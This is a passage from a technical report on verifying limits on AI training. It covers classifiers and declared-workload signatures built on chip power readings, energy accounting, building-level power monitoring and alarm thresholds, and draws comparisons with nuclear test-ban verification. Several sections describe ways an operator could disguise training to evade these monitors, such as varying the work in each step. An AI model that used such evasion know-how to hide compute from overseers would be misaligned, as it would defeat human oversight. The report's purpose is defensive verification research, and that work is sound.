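In these figures, training falls in the middle of the range for inference. Ruf and Detyniecki served one request at a time, and a commercial service would generate text much more efficiently by processing many requests together. But the two programs that read the same prompt already differ by more than twice as much as training and inference do.

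An operator's token counts would help if the verifier could trust them and knew which software was running. Without them, the energy argument mainly shows that an operator who trains in secret must either draw more power or do less of the declared work, which limits how much training the operator can hide on a given chip. It does not show that a given power reading comes from training. Even the number of operations is hard to infer from power, as Kimpson and colleagues found when they varied the energy used per operation.

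In the version of the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari propose to deploy, the stage that separates training from inference relies on the shape and rhythm of the readings. It does not receive the average power, partly because absolute levels vary from chip to chip.

### Small jobs and few kinds of permitted work

Frontier training runs use thousands of chips, but Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight per job, all in one server, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to be at least as distinctive because their chips must communicate so much. This is plausible, but they cannot confirm it with their data. They credit part of their success on multi-chip jobs to traffic between chips, yet the only traffic measured in the nine readings is between a chip and its host computer. The classifier could have detected traffic between chips only indirectly, for instance through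 pauses in power draw.

The evidence at a larger scale comes from simulation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues tracked the cycle of computing and communication, which repeats about once a second, in a whole site's simulated power use. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It does not need labelled examples, but it responds to any load with a similar cycle. A recording of one real cluster of a few thousand chips would now be more useful than recordings of another hundred jobs on a single server.

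The tests cover permitted workloads even less well. Operators use AI chips for inference more than for any other permitted work, and in practice they serve many users at once. According to *From Servers to Sites* (2026), modern serving software combines prefill for new requests with decode for older ones in the same batch, so power draw depends on the mix at each moment. Rahman and Tajdari list multi-user serving among the workloads they did not test. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contain no decode, only repeated passes over a prompt. The false-alarm rate on an ordinary busy chatbot service is therefore unknown for both classifiers.

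Rahman and Tajdari's 98.2% rests on 26,496 windows, but these came from 1,396 runs, about 19 from each. A new 30-second window started every 15 seconds, so neighbouring windows shared half their readings. If a classifier mistakes one job for training, it will probably make the same mistake in most of that job's windows, so the number of windows overstates the number of separate cases tested. Rahman and Tajdari avoided the worst error by keeping all of a run's windows together, either among the classifier's examples or in the test set. But other runs of the same workload could still be among the examples, and only the test that left out whole workloads rules this out.

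The same caution applies to work that has nothing to do with AI. Rahman and Tajdari list 16 such workloads. Gargiulo and Kulp have 25, but apart from an idle chip these are single operations in a loop, such as sorting numbers or copying memory, and none is a complete simulation or rendering job. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on n kinds of permitted work, chosen at random. With 95% confidence, the share of all such kinds that would fool it is then at most

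1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 17% for n = 16 and 11% for n = 25. Even after a perfect score on either set, one in nine kinds of job could still set off the alarm. The real uncertainty is larger, because neither team chose its workloads at random.

### Prefill mistaken for training

Prefill is the permitted workload most likely to be mistaken for training. According to *From Servers to Sites*, it runs a chip at 80 to 90% of its rated power, compared with 40 to 60% for decode. It also consists of the same forward pass that begins every training step.

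Rahman and Tajdari compared training with other workloads by the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory, a ratio engineers use to predict whether arithmetic or memory will limit a job. On an H100 chip, 101 of 286 non-training set-ups (35%) had ratios within the range seen in training. Prefill with 32-bit numbers matched training almost exactly. Rahman and Tajdari concluded that a monitor cannot rely on such a ratio and has to follow how the readings change over time.

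Kimpson then tested Gargiulo and Kulp's method on new recordings, using their published data to fit two classifiers. The first was fitted only to the ordinary recordings, and the second also to examples of disguised training. Both labelled every window of honest training correctly and never mistook decode for training. The first flagged 2.4% of prefill windows as training, and the second flagged all of them.

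This is surprising at first, because Gargiulo and Kulp's inference examples were passes over a prompt. Kimpson does not establish the cause, but a likely one is the disguised examples, many of which are mostly inference with a little training mixed in, though all are labelled "training". A classifier fitted to them may learn to treat prefill itself as a sign of training. Kimpson's model was also much smaller, with 168 million weights compared with at least 4 billion for Gargiulo and Kulp's.

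The prefill data came from a single run of about 14 minutes, so the 100% figure describes only one workload, not a fleet. Kimpson also used a close copy of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier rather than the original. The copy was 91% accurate on their data, compared with the 97% they reported, probably in part because it sampled and filtered the current differently.

Kimpson also fitted a classifier to 300 new recordings, which followed the published design and included no disguised training. It did well on the same kind of data, with a macro-averaged F1 of 0.933, but still flagged all of the prefill. This may be partly due to the threshold, which Kimpson set using only recordings of decode and idle chips.

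Adding the missing workload to the training examples largely fixed the problem. A classifier trained on Kimpson's prefill run flagged only 4% of it, although the test was favorable because the classifier had already seen the same run. To rely on a classifier, a verifier would have to record the operator's permitted work on the operator's chips, and repeat this when the operator serves a new model or changes its software. The published accuracy figures can't replace these recordings, since Kimpson found nothing in either of the two fitted classifiers that a verifier could have used to tell which one would fail.

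## Checking activity against a declaration

A verifier can avoid much of the trouble that classifiers have with unfamiliar permitted work by checking whether the chips did what their operator declared. The operator declares every job the chips will run, the verifier records sensor readings of those jobs, and later readings that don't match raise an alarm. This way, the verifier doesn't need to know what training looks like.

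Checking activity against a declaration requires a stricter agreement than a ban on training. Under a ban alone, an operator may switch from serving a chatbot to simulating the weather without telling anyone. If the operator must declare its workloads, it has to explain any unannounced switch. Kimpson argues that this strictness makes the method workable, because software that looks for unusual behaviour does badly when there is no limit on what counts as usual.

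A matching signal shows at most that the chips did what the operator said. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checking that the declared work obeys the rules from checking that the known data centres did nothing else. Sensors help only with the second task. If an operator declared a forbidden training run, the run's signal would still match the declaration.

### Signatures recorded with temporary access

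Scher and Thiergart described the method in 2024 as a way to deal with states that would accept slower training to disguise it as inference. They also expected states to refuse inspectors permanent access to their code, so they proposed granting access once, for long enough to take good measurements.

Inspectors would read the code on a cluster until they were sure what the cluster was running, for example a particular Llama 3 model on 128 H100s. Meanwhile, they would record the chips' power draw or network traffic as the workload's signature. The inspectors would then give up their access to the code, and the verifier would keep comparing the chips' activity with the signature. If the two differed, inspectors would look at the code again and decide whether the operator had broken the agreement or merely started a new job that needed its own signature.

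Signatures should be harder to evade than a classifier, because hidden training would have to look like one particular job rather than just unlike training. Signatures may also protect secrets fairly well. A model should load the chips in much the same way whether it answers questions about sport or cybersecurity, so inspectors can record the signature on harmless prompts. Inspectors would still see valuable code during the recording, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that they might have to live on site with restricted contact with home.

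Scher and Thiergart thought the method could be ready within two years. They left open which measurements to use, how finely to define a workload and whether signatures would be specific enough. Baker and colleagues suggested a variant in which the verifier records the signatures on its own similar chips. This avoids the inspectors' long stay, but it works only if signatures recorded on one set of machines also apply to another.

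### What makes a template trustworthy

Arms control specialists have worked on a similar problem for nuclear warheads. A state that promises to dismantle warheads hands over an object, and inspectors must confirm that it is a real warhead without learning how it works. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), the US national laboratories developed a method called template verification, which compares each object with a "golden copy" that inspectors have already accepted as genuine. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) explains how to protect the design by using the same physical process to encrypt the measurements of the object and the golden copy, so that inspectors compare only the encrypted results.

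The check then works only if the golden copy is real. The usual proposal, described in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), is to pick a warhead at random from a deployed missile during a surprise visit. The country's deterrent relies on those missiles, so they should carry real warheads.

Kimpson likens the recordings of declared work to the golden copy. The analogy is a good one, but a surprise visit is less useful in a data centre, because a deployed missile has to carry a real warhead, whereas a chip that is serving customers may be doing something else at the same time. The verifier therefore has to control what runs during the recording, not just choose when it happens. Scher and Thiergart thought it unclear how much access inspectors would need to be confident of this.

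### A test on one chip

In November 2026 Kimpson published what appears to be the first test of a signature check on readings taken from outside the chip. A current probe on the supply cable of one H200 recorded 23.4 hours of activity in 62 runs over several days. The declared work was a small language model processing prompts, generating answers or idling. Other runs contained undisguised training, training disguised in five ways, and work unrelated to AI.

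Kimpson fitted an isolation forest to the declared work alone. This algorithm describes each five-second window of the recording by 25 features, then picks a feature at random and splits the windows in two at a random value, again and again, until each one stands alone. Unusual windows separate after fewer splits. The score is

s = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of splits a window needed and c the number expected for an ordinary one. An ordinary window scores about 0.5. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using separate recordings of declared work, and it came out at 0.629, which a window exceeds if it separates after fewer than about two-thirds of the usual number of splits.

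The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including all five kinds of disguise, although the model had been fitted without examples of any of them. Kimpson then ran the check as a continuous monitor on a day of recordings not used for fitting. The monitor raised an alarm when it flagged three of five successive windows. It caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among declared inference, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

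The false-alarm result is weaker than it looks, because 8.35 of the 8.8 hours were idle time. The monitor ran for only 0.475 hours while the chip was generating answers, and it raised no alarm in that time. If false alarms arrive at random, seeing none in E hours gives a 95% upper bound on their rate of about 3/E per hour, which here is 6.3 an hour. Even a small fraction of that rate would produce an unmanageable number of alarms across thousands of chips.

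The table compares the check with three classifiers that Kimpson tested on the same chip. The third column gives the share of windows that each method detected in the hidden run that looked most like declared work.

| Method | Examples it needs | Hardest hidden run detected | Declared answer-writing wrongly flagged | Meaning of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | declared work | 100% | 0.6% | undeclared work |
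| Classifier with examples of disguise | declared work, training, disguises, non-AI work | 100% | 1.5% | training |
| Classifier without examples of disguise | declared work, training, non-AI work | 100% | 5.3% | training |
| Classifier fitted to separate recordings that followed an earlier study's design | inference, training, non-AI work | 0.6% | 0.0% | training |

A classifier given examples of the operator's own permitted work did nearly as well as the signature check, so much of the benefit seems to come from recording that work on the operator's chip, whichever algorithm the verifier then uses. Unlike the classifier, the signature check doesn't require anyone to guess in advance what disguises an operator might use.

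Kimpson did not adjust the disguises to defeat this detector or include the disguise that most reduced detection in earlier studies. The test also used only one small model on one chip, so it is evidence that the method can work but does not show how well it would work against a state.

### Loud and silent failures

A signature check is only as good as its recordings, and Kimpson found that it can fail in two very different ways.

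A monitor fails loudly when it raises alarms on declared work. This can happen without any dishonesty, for example if the operator declares three kinds of work and the inspectors record only one. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Such a monitor is useless, but the failure is obvious, and the inspectors can record what they missed.

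A silent failure is much worse. If the operator manages to run training while the verifier records the declared work, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal. It then misses hidden training but, like a working monitor, raises no alarm during declared work. Long periods without an alarm are therefore no evidence that the monitor works.

To check that a monitor works, the verifier needs a positive control, a known training job run on purpose to see whether the monitor flags it. In one of Kimpson's silent failures, the monitor flagged 0.17% of the windows of an ordinary training job, compared with 100% for a working monitor, so a single control would have exposed the failure. In another, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed training that was better hidden. Kimpson concludes that a control must resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden work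 it represents does.

The verifier can fit the monitor without examples of disguised training but needs some to test it, which reduces the method's main advantage. Because the controls are themselves training jobs, an agreement that allowed only inference would need an exception for them.

Weapons inspectors call the steps that convince them their equipment works and has not been tampered with "authentication". *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes authentication as an open problem in arms control, despite several field demonstrations. Positive controls can partly authenticate a chip monitor, but they cannot replace witnessed recordings because they test only the kinds of training that the verifier thought of.

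The recordings also need to cover several days. Kimpson fitted a model to about four minutes of answer-writing from a single day. The model flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the original run. With recordings from several days, the full check flagged only 5 of 850 windows of this work.

### Accounting for the energy

A verifier can also ask whether the declared work explains all the energy that a chip used. Kimpson and colleagues examined this on A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. In their worst case, an operator could hide work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity, even when the verifier knows how many operations the operator declared and in which number format.

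The verifier's own uncertainty determines how much could be hidden. Suppose that declared work fills a share h of the chip's capacity of F operations per second. The verifier knows the energy of a declared operation only to within a range of width Δr, and the chip's background power only to within ΔP. If each hidden operation takes at least r_c, then the energy readings limit hidden work, as a share of capacity, to

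(h × Δr + ΔP / F) / r_c

Hidden work also needs free time on the chip, so time becomes the tighter limit when h is high. The two limits meet at h = 0.42. Kimpson and colleagues measured Δr as 1.09 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), ΔP as 41.2 watts and r_c as 0.51 picojoules, and F is 312 trillion. At h = 0.42, the formula gives (0.46 + 0.13) / 0.51, or about 1.16.

A verifier who knows more can reduce the total. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

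| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work the readings cannot exclude, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Declared operations and their number format | 1.16 |
| Energy of the declared work, from re-running it on the verifier's own chips | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as two language-model computations that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| Background power is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

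A declaration lowers the figure from 1.16 to 0.34 if the verifier can re-run the work and knows the clock speed at which the operator's chip ran. No method of finding out that speed is ready, and without it the figure stays near 1. The 0.34 also depends on an assumed difference between the verifier's chips and the operator's, and Kimpson and colleagues measured that difference only among A100s of the same type.

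They took these readings from the chip's own energy counter and have no version of the formula for a whole site. If the lowest figure, 0.059, held across 100,000 H100s, the work of 5,900 chips could go undetected, enough to pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about two days. Energy accounting therefore looks more useful for a limit of 10^26, which the same hidden capacity would take more than six months to reach.

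The whole calculation assumes that the declared work really ran, which a power meter cannot confirm. The gateway proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which fingerprints a site's outside traffic, could help with this, because the verifier can check records at random. If the operator misreported a fraction p of the records, k random checks would find at least one false record with probability

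1 − (1 − p)^k

If each check has a 0.1% chance of finding a mismatch, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, regardless of how much traffic the site handles. The gateway is still a design, and repeating a model's output exactly enough to check it is itself a hard problem.

### From the chip to the building

Signature checks and energy accounting both need an instrument at every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by Kimpson and colleagues, tests in simulation a method that needs only one meter on the building's supply.

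Kimpson and colleagues simulated two versions of the same site. In one, declared inference has 90% of the peak computing power, and in the other a large training run replaces it. Both versions also contain eight small training and fine-tuning jobs. A simple search for a cycle of fixed length does badly, because the length of a training step drifts as chips heat up or slow down. They therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research for tracking a faint tone as its pitch drifts.

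The method cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames. In each frame it calculates, for 23 frequencies around one cycle a second, a contrast L, which is the logarithm of the power at that frequency divided by the median across all 23. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score

V = (sum of L along the path − number of frequency steps the path moves) / 36

Because of the deduction for movement, a slowly drifting tone scores higher than random noise that jumps about. With the alarm threshold set on simulated declared work for a 1% false-alarm rate, the method caught every training run whose rhythm was steady or wandered moderately, and 96% of those that wandered most. A fixed-frequency search caught 98% of the steady runs but 23% of those that wandered moderately.

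They also tested eight ways an operator might change a run's schedule to hide it. The method caught at least 95% of recordings in 43 of 46 settings. The main exception was varying the amount of work in each step, which hid up to 73% of five-minute recordings. This did not slow the chips, but in a small experiment on a real A100, the model needed 93% more computation to learn equally well.

A verifier who watches for longer can combine the recordings. For each one, let p be the share of honest recordings that score at least as high. The verifier multiplies a running total by 1/(2√p), which is 5 for p = 0.01 and one half for p = 1, and raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000. Five recordings in a row with p = 0.01 are enough. The chance of ever falsely accusing an honest site stays below one in 1,000, provided that its recordings are independent. Over one simulated day, the rule caught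 87% of the best-hidden runs. Most of the rest would probably have escaped however long the verifier watched.

The method responds to any load with a rhythm like training's, so it could wrongly implicate an honest operator. In a separate simulation, five loads that trained no model were classified as training at least 97% of the time. They included an ordinary program with a similar cycle and a chip's own power controller.

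The simulated training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and have not compared it with real readings. The threshold depends on that model, so the 1% false-alarm rate is the least certain number in the study. They suggest that a real verifier would set the threshold from the site's own power readings, taken when no training was running. This raises the golden copy problem again, because inspectors would have to be sure that the whole building contained no large training run when the readings were taken.

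### What it costs to declare everything

Kimpson's operator declared three states of one model on one chip. A commercial site might serve 20 models on three types of chip, which makes 120 combinations of model, chip and inference phase (reading the prompt or writing the output). Four 15-minute recordings of each would take 120 chip-hours, which is very little for a large cluster. The recordings would take much more of the inspectors' time, since they would have to witness every session and come back whenever the operator changed a model or its serving software. Real serving also mixes the two phases, which Kimpson recorded separately. Nobody has tested how the number of recordings grows with a realistic declaration.

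Scher and Thiergart hoped that a few signatures would cover a large share of AI chips, because most inference would use a few popular models. That seems reasonable for sites that only serve customers, but much less so for research clusters, where engineers run new code every day.

More declared work may also make the check less sensitive. In Kimpson's test, declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while open training, non-AI work and training run alongside inference scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The ranges overlap slightly, and each new declared job could widen the declared range. If an agreement allows small training jobs, the operator can legitimately declare them, and the recordings will then contain training. The check could do little to distinguish a chip in a permitted small run from one in a prohibited large run. It therefore suits an agreement that allows only inference, while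 checking a limit on the size of runs requires records that a verifier can re-run.

A signature check can flag undeclared work without distinguishing training from, for example, a climate simulation. During Kimpson's 0.95 hours of undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was correctly in alarm 99.8% of the time. But an alarm doesn't show that the work is training, and a higher score does not make training more likely. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must investigate but which may have an innocent explanation.

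Hundreds of researchers run their own programs on a university supercomputer, so the signature check would raise constant alarms unless operators constantly updated their declarations. A training classifier looks like the better first test there, since Kimpson's flagged none of the same non-AI work. The signature check looks better at a site that serves a handful of models all year, and the verifier could run the classifier on the same recording to decide how urgently to send someone.

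## Setting the alarm threshold for a large fleet

A classifier and a signature check each score every few-second stretch of a chip's activity, and the verifier must decide how high a score sets off an alarm. A lower threshold catches more hidden training but also flags more permitted work. When Kimpson tested the signature check on one chip, it caught every hidden training episode whether the threshold was set to flag 1%, 5% or 10% of the declared work used for calibration. The choice is much harder for a fleet of 100,000 chips, because permitted work can outnumber prohibited work so heavily that most alarms are false even when the false-alarm rate is low.

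### What a flag means when training is rare

Suppose 1,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 are secretly training a model, and the monitor on each chip has the error rates Rahman and Tajdari measured for their telemetry classifier. The monitors would flag 989 of the training chips (98.9%) and about 3,029 of the other 99,000 (3.06%), so only about a quarter of the 4,018 flags would be correct.

In Rahman and Tajdari's own test, 97.4% of the flags were right. The classifier is the same, but a little over half of the windows in their test came from training, compared with 1% of the chips here. Statisticians call the share of true cases among everything tested the base rate. If b is the base rate, d the share of training that the monitor flags and f the share of other work that it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

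b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

| Chips in training, out of 100,000 | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 49,450 | 1,530 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 9,890 | 2,754 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |
| 100 | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |
| 0 | 0 | 3,060 | 0% |

If most operators comply with a ban on training, inspectors will mostly work in the last row.

Lowering the false-alarm rate would do more to make flags reliable than catching more training chips. Catching all 1,000 training chips would add only 11 true flags, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove about 1,500 false ones. If 1% of chips are training, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.11%, roughly 1/28 of the measured rate, for 90% of flags to be correct.

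The classifier's confidence scores need the same correction. Rahman and Tajdari gave training and other work equal weight when they fitted the classifier, so a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of training only if half of the chips are training. If only 1% are training, the same score means about an 8% chance, and a verifier would need a score of about 0.999 to reach a 90% chance.

### One alarm in 8.8 hours

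Kimpson's signature check raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would raise

100,000 × 24 / 8.8 ≈ 270,000

false alarms a day. This is arithmetic on a single event, and nobody should quote it as a forecast. One alarm in 8.8 hours is statistically compatible with anything from about 7,000 to 1.5 million a day across the fleet. Even the lowest of these figures would mean an alarm every 12 seconds.

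Those hours also poorly represent a working fleet's activity, because the chip was active for only half an hour of them. Even the idle readings varied between days. The check flagged 0.1% of idle windows on the test day but 9% on the following day, the day Kimpson used to set the threshold.

Kimpson's classifier, fitted to examples of both training and declared work, shows how fragile a threshold can be. Kimpson's rule set each threshold at the score that 5% of the calibration windows exceeded. The classifier scored 98.8% of those windows at exactly zero, so its threshold was also zero. Once the first stage had labelled a window as AI work, a single "training" vote among the second stage's 500 decision trees could flag it. The classifier raised three alarms in the half hour of answer-writing.

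A verifier would need far more recordings to promise a tolerable number of alarms. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet of 100,000 chips will raise fewer than ten false alarms a day, the verifier would have to run the monitor on about 720,000 chip-hours of permitted work (1,000 chips for a month) without an alarm. The data would be cheap to collect through chip telemetry, but collecting it with electrical current probes would require a thousand instruments.

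Both calculations also treat every chip as a separate trial, but the errors on neighbouring chips are correlated. Suppose the fleet runs 50 jobs on 2,000 chips each. A monitor that misclassifies one job as training will probably flag all 2,000 of its chips. With an error rate of 3%, the average number of false flags would still be 3,000 chips, but inspectors would have only one or two jobs to investigate. A real scheme would therefore assess whole clusters over days.

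### Requiring several flags in a row

The simplest remedy is a persistence rule, which raises an alarm only when several windows close together are flagged. Kimpson's monitor required three flagged windows out of five. If errors were independent across windows, this rule would cut Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate from 3.06% to 0.027%. In the first example, it would produce about 27 false flags and keep almost all of the 1,000 true ones, so 97% of the flags would be correct.

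Errors do not seem to be independent, though. Rahman and Tajdari tried windows of up to two minutes, and accuracy stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% for windows of 15 seconds or longer. If random noise had caused the mistakes, longer windows should have removed most of them. It seems more likely that the classifier keeps misclassifying the same jobs, which a persistence rule cannot correct. In Kimpson's prefill test, one classifier flagged every window of prefill, so it would have raised an alarm under any persistence rule.

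Kimpson's own rule is also weaker than it sounds, because its five-second windows start one second apart, so one brief disturbance falls inside five successive windows. Kimpson tried rules from two-of-three to five-of-five. Every rule caught all 188 hidden episodes, and none raised more than two alarms during answer-writing or four during idle time. These results suggest that the exact rule matters little on one chip, but they do not show how a rule that spans hours would perform.

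A verifier often has time to wait that long. Under the earlier assumptions for H100s, 1,000 chips need about 12 days to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, while all 100,000 would need less than three hours. The verifier could therefore base the waiting time on how many linked chips the monitor has flagged, watching a few hundred for days but investigating half the fleet immediately.

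### Pooling chips, days and signals

Averaging the scores of all the chips in a job should cancel errors that differ from chip to chip. How much it helps depends on r, the correlation between the errors on any two of the chips. Scores from n chips carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r = 0.1, a thousand chips are worth about ten. With at most eight chips in a job, the tests on real hardware could not measure r across a cluster.

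A single meter on the building's supply avoids the problem of 100,000 separate tests. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, each five-minute recording had a 1% chance of a false alarm, so testing each recording on its own would still produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site. Combining the recordings into a running total reduced this to three in 2,000 simulated honest days. Counting the flagged recordings instead gave two false alarms in 2,000 days, but this method caught fewer hidden runs and required the verifier to fix the length of the observation in advance.

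The running total shrinks while a site is honest, and after one honest day it is typically near 10^−24. If training starts the next day, the alarm is delayed while the total climbs from there to the alarm level of 1,000. The verifier would therefore have to restart the count regularly, and every restart gives an honest site another chance of a false alarm. With 100 sites and a restart each day, the simulated rate implies about one false alarm a week, which a small team of inspectors could handle.

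That figure comes from simulated data, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that a real site's false alarms could be correlated, for example because the same background load runs for weeks. They suggest borrowing a practice from gravitational-wave astronomy, where researchers keep a catalogue of frequencies that their own instruments produce and discard any detection that matches one. A verifier could keep a similar list for each site, but it would need access to the hardware to compile the list and would miss any training signal at a listed frequency.

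Combining different signals could help more than combining similar ones. A flag from Rahman and Tajdari's classifier multiplies the odds of training by 98.9/3.06, or about 32. If 1% of chips are training, the odds rise from 1:99 to about 1:3. A second flag from an equally accurate method that makes unrelated mistakes would raise the odds to more than 10:1. If the second method made the same mistakes as the first, its flag would add nothing.

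Kimpson's results weakly suggest that two methods can err at different times. The signature check's only false alarm came while the chip was idle, and the classifier's three came while the chip was generating answers. A rule that required both methods to agree would have raised no false alarms in the 8.8 hours, and each method caught all 188 episodes by itself. Kimpson did not test such a rule, and both methods used the same probe and features. Even zero false alarms in 8.8 hours would be compatible with about 800,000 a day across the fleet.

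A second test can also add false alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp added one that relabels a recording from inference to training if it contains the kind of dip that an optimizer update leaves in the current. Because the test can only add flags, they chose the lowest threshold that relabelled none of their 420 recordings of inference and non-AI work, which guaranteed no new false alarms on those recordings. When they set the threshold on some of the recordings and tested it on the others, it did add false alarms. Even if the threshold had been chosen on separate data, zero errors in 420 recordings would be compatible with an error rate of 0.7%, or more than 120 five-second recordings per chip per day.

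### Earthquakes, tests and the data centre

Seismologists trying to detect nuclear tests faced similar base rates. Earthquakes far outnumbered underground nuclear tests even when the nuclear powers carried out one a week, and tests have since become much rarer (last row).

| Period | Earthquakes counted | Earthquakes a year | Underground tests a year | Earthquakes per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
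| Early 1960s to early 1990s | magnitude 4 and above | about 7,500 | about 50 | about 150 |
| Early 1960s to early 1990s | magnitude 3 and above | about 60,000 | about 50 | about 1,200 |
| 2006 to 2017 (North Korea's six tests) | magnitude 4 and above | about 7,500 | 0.5 | about 15,000 |

In the last of these periods, a method that misclassified 2% of earthquakes as explosions would have raised about 300 false alarms for every real test.

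The organization set up under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 deals with this through event screening, which removes events that show no sign of being an explosion. Its International Data Centre in Vienna receives signals from the monitoring network, locates the events and then screens them. A prototype of the centre near Washington reported about 100,000 events in its first five years. The screening uses the same evidence of depth, location and surface waves that other seismologists use, but removes an event only where the answer is clear. For example, Richards gives a rule that removes an event if analysts are confident that it was more than 10 kilometres deep.

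Screening rules must be cautious so that they don't discard a nuclear test. In a preliminary study of the prototype's data, comparing surface and body waves removed about 80% of shallow events and no nuclear explosions. A conservative rule based on regional waves removed more than 60% of events of magnitude 3.5 and above. Keeping an event does not amount to accusing a state of a test. The centre gives technical advice, but the treaty leaves each member state to decide what an event was, and states have sometimes used unidentified events for political purposes.

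According to the National Academy of Sciences' *CTBT Monitoring Capability* (2002), one or two of roughly 20,000 events a year needed special attention. Among them were two mine collapses in 1995 and the explosions connected with the loss of a Russian submarine in 2000. For such cases, analysts collected additional records from stations outside the treaty's network. This was practical because the quick rules had already dealt with almost all the other events.

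A chip verifier could screen in the same way, starting with facts that rule out a large training run. A chip that drew almost no power all day cannot have contributed much to one, and a customer whose total computing falls far below the limit cannot have either. If such rules removed 80% of the non-training chips, the first example would have about 600 false flags instead of 3,029, and 62% of all flags would be correct.

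This assumes that the classifier does no worse on the chips that remain. It would probably do worse, because screening would remove the easy cases and leave the prefill servers. If all the false flags came from work that the screen could not exclude, screening would not remove any of them. Nobody has published a test of this kind of screening on a fleet. An operator can also influence a chip's power draw much more easily than a state can influence the depth of an earthquake.

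### Why a regulator and a cloud provider would choose differently

A regulator's preference for a low threshold and a cloud provider's for a high one both follow from what each kind of error costs. If a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, it is worth acting on a flag when the chance that it is right exceeds

F / (F + M)

A regulator that considers a missed training run 100 times as bad as an unnecessary inquiry should act on any flag with more than a 1% chance of being right. A provider that considers reporting an innocent customer ten times as bad as missing a guilty one should wait until the chance is 91%. In the first example, a quarter of the flags are right, so the regulator should follow them up and the provider should not. These ratios are invented, but those of real regulators and providers would probably differ in the same direction.

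Richards and Zavales describe a similar disagreement in the 1959 nuclear talks. Soviet delegates wanted to consider inspections only for events with positive signs of an explosion. Western delegates replied that no such signs existed and proposed rules that the Soviets thought would leave most recorded events open to suspicion.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the verifier does next. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous signs, from requests for clarification through focused investigations and more intrusive checks to temporary pauses of a cluster and partial penalties. Stopping 10,000 chips for a day is far more expensive than asking the operator a question. It therefore makes sense to give each response its own threshold, with a low one for questions and a very high one for pauses.

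Cloud providers and treaty inspectors also face different base rates. A provider can restrict the classifier to customers who rent at least a thousand linked chips. If 30% of those customers are training a model, 93% of the flags will be right, even though the classifier is no better. Inspectors at a site that has promised to run only inference may never encounter a training run, and nearly all of their flags will be false. If they still want a low threshold, their first response has to be easy to repeat thousands of times, such as an automatic request for the flagged job's log.

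## From alarm to accusation in the nuclear test-ban record

Automatically requesting a job's log would resolve many alarms with little effort. The rest would go to inspectors and then to governments, which would have to decide how much doubt they could accept. Governments that tried to limit nuclear testing faced the same decision for forty years, and three of their disputes show what can follow an ambiguous signal.

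### Bargaining over inspections, 1958 to 1963

The experts at Geneva in 1958 expected their proposed network to identify 90% of events as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the other 10%, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100. The conference did not settle who would order these visits. Western delegates wanted every unidentified event to lead to an inspection. The Soviets wanted an international commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

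The Nevada tests of October 1958 then raised the American estimate of unidentified events. Carl Romney, the Air Force seismologist, told Congress to expect 700 to 3,000 a year worldwide, about thirty times as many as the experts had assumed. Richards and Zavales point out that only two of the eight explosions in the series had produced usable seismic data. The Soviet delegation at first refused to consider the results because the Americans had not used the type of seismograph the conference had specified.

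The Soviets also objected, with better reason, that the American averages included readings taken 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from the explosions, where the Earth's structure weakens seismic waves. These readings lowered the calculated magnitudes. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so a lower magnitude for a given yield meant that many more earthquakes could be mistaken for a test.

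An annual quota of inspections could avoid this argument, because the two sides would not have to agree on which events were suspicious. In February 1960 the United States proposed a ban on underground tests above magnitude 4.75, with about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. According to Richards and Zavales, the quota was meant to cover 30% of unidentified events, while *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) gives the share as 20%. The United States lowered the number of inspections it asked for over the next three years, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* and other records.

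| Date | Inspections a year the United States wanted | Inspections a year the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | fewer than its earlier 12 to 20 | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

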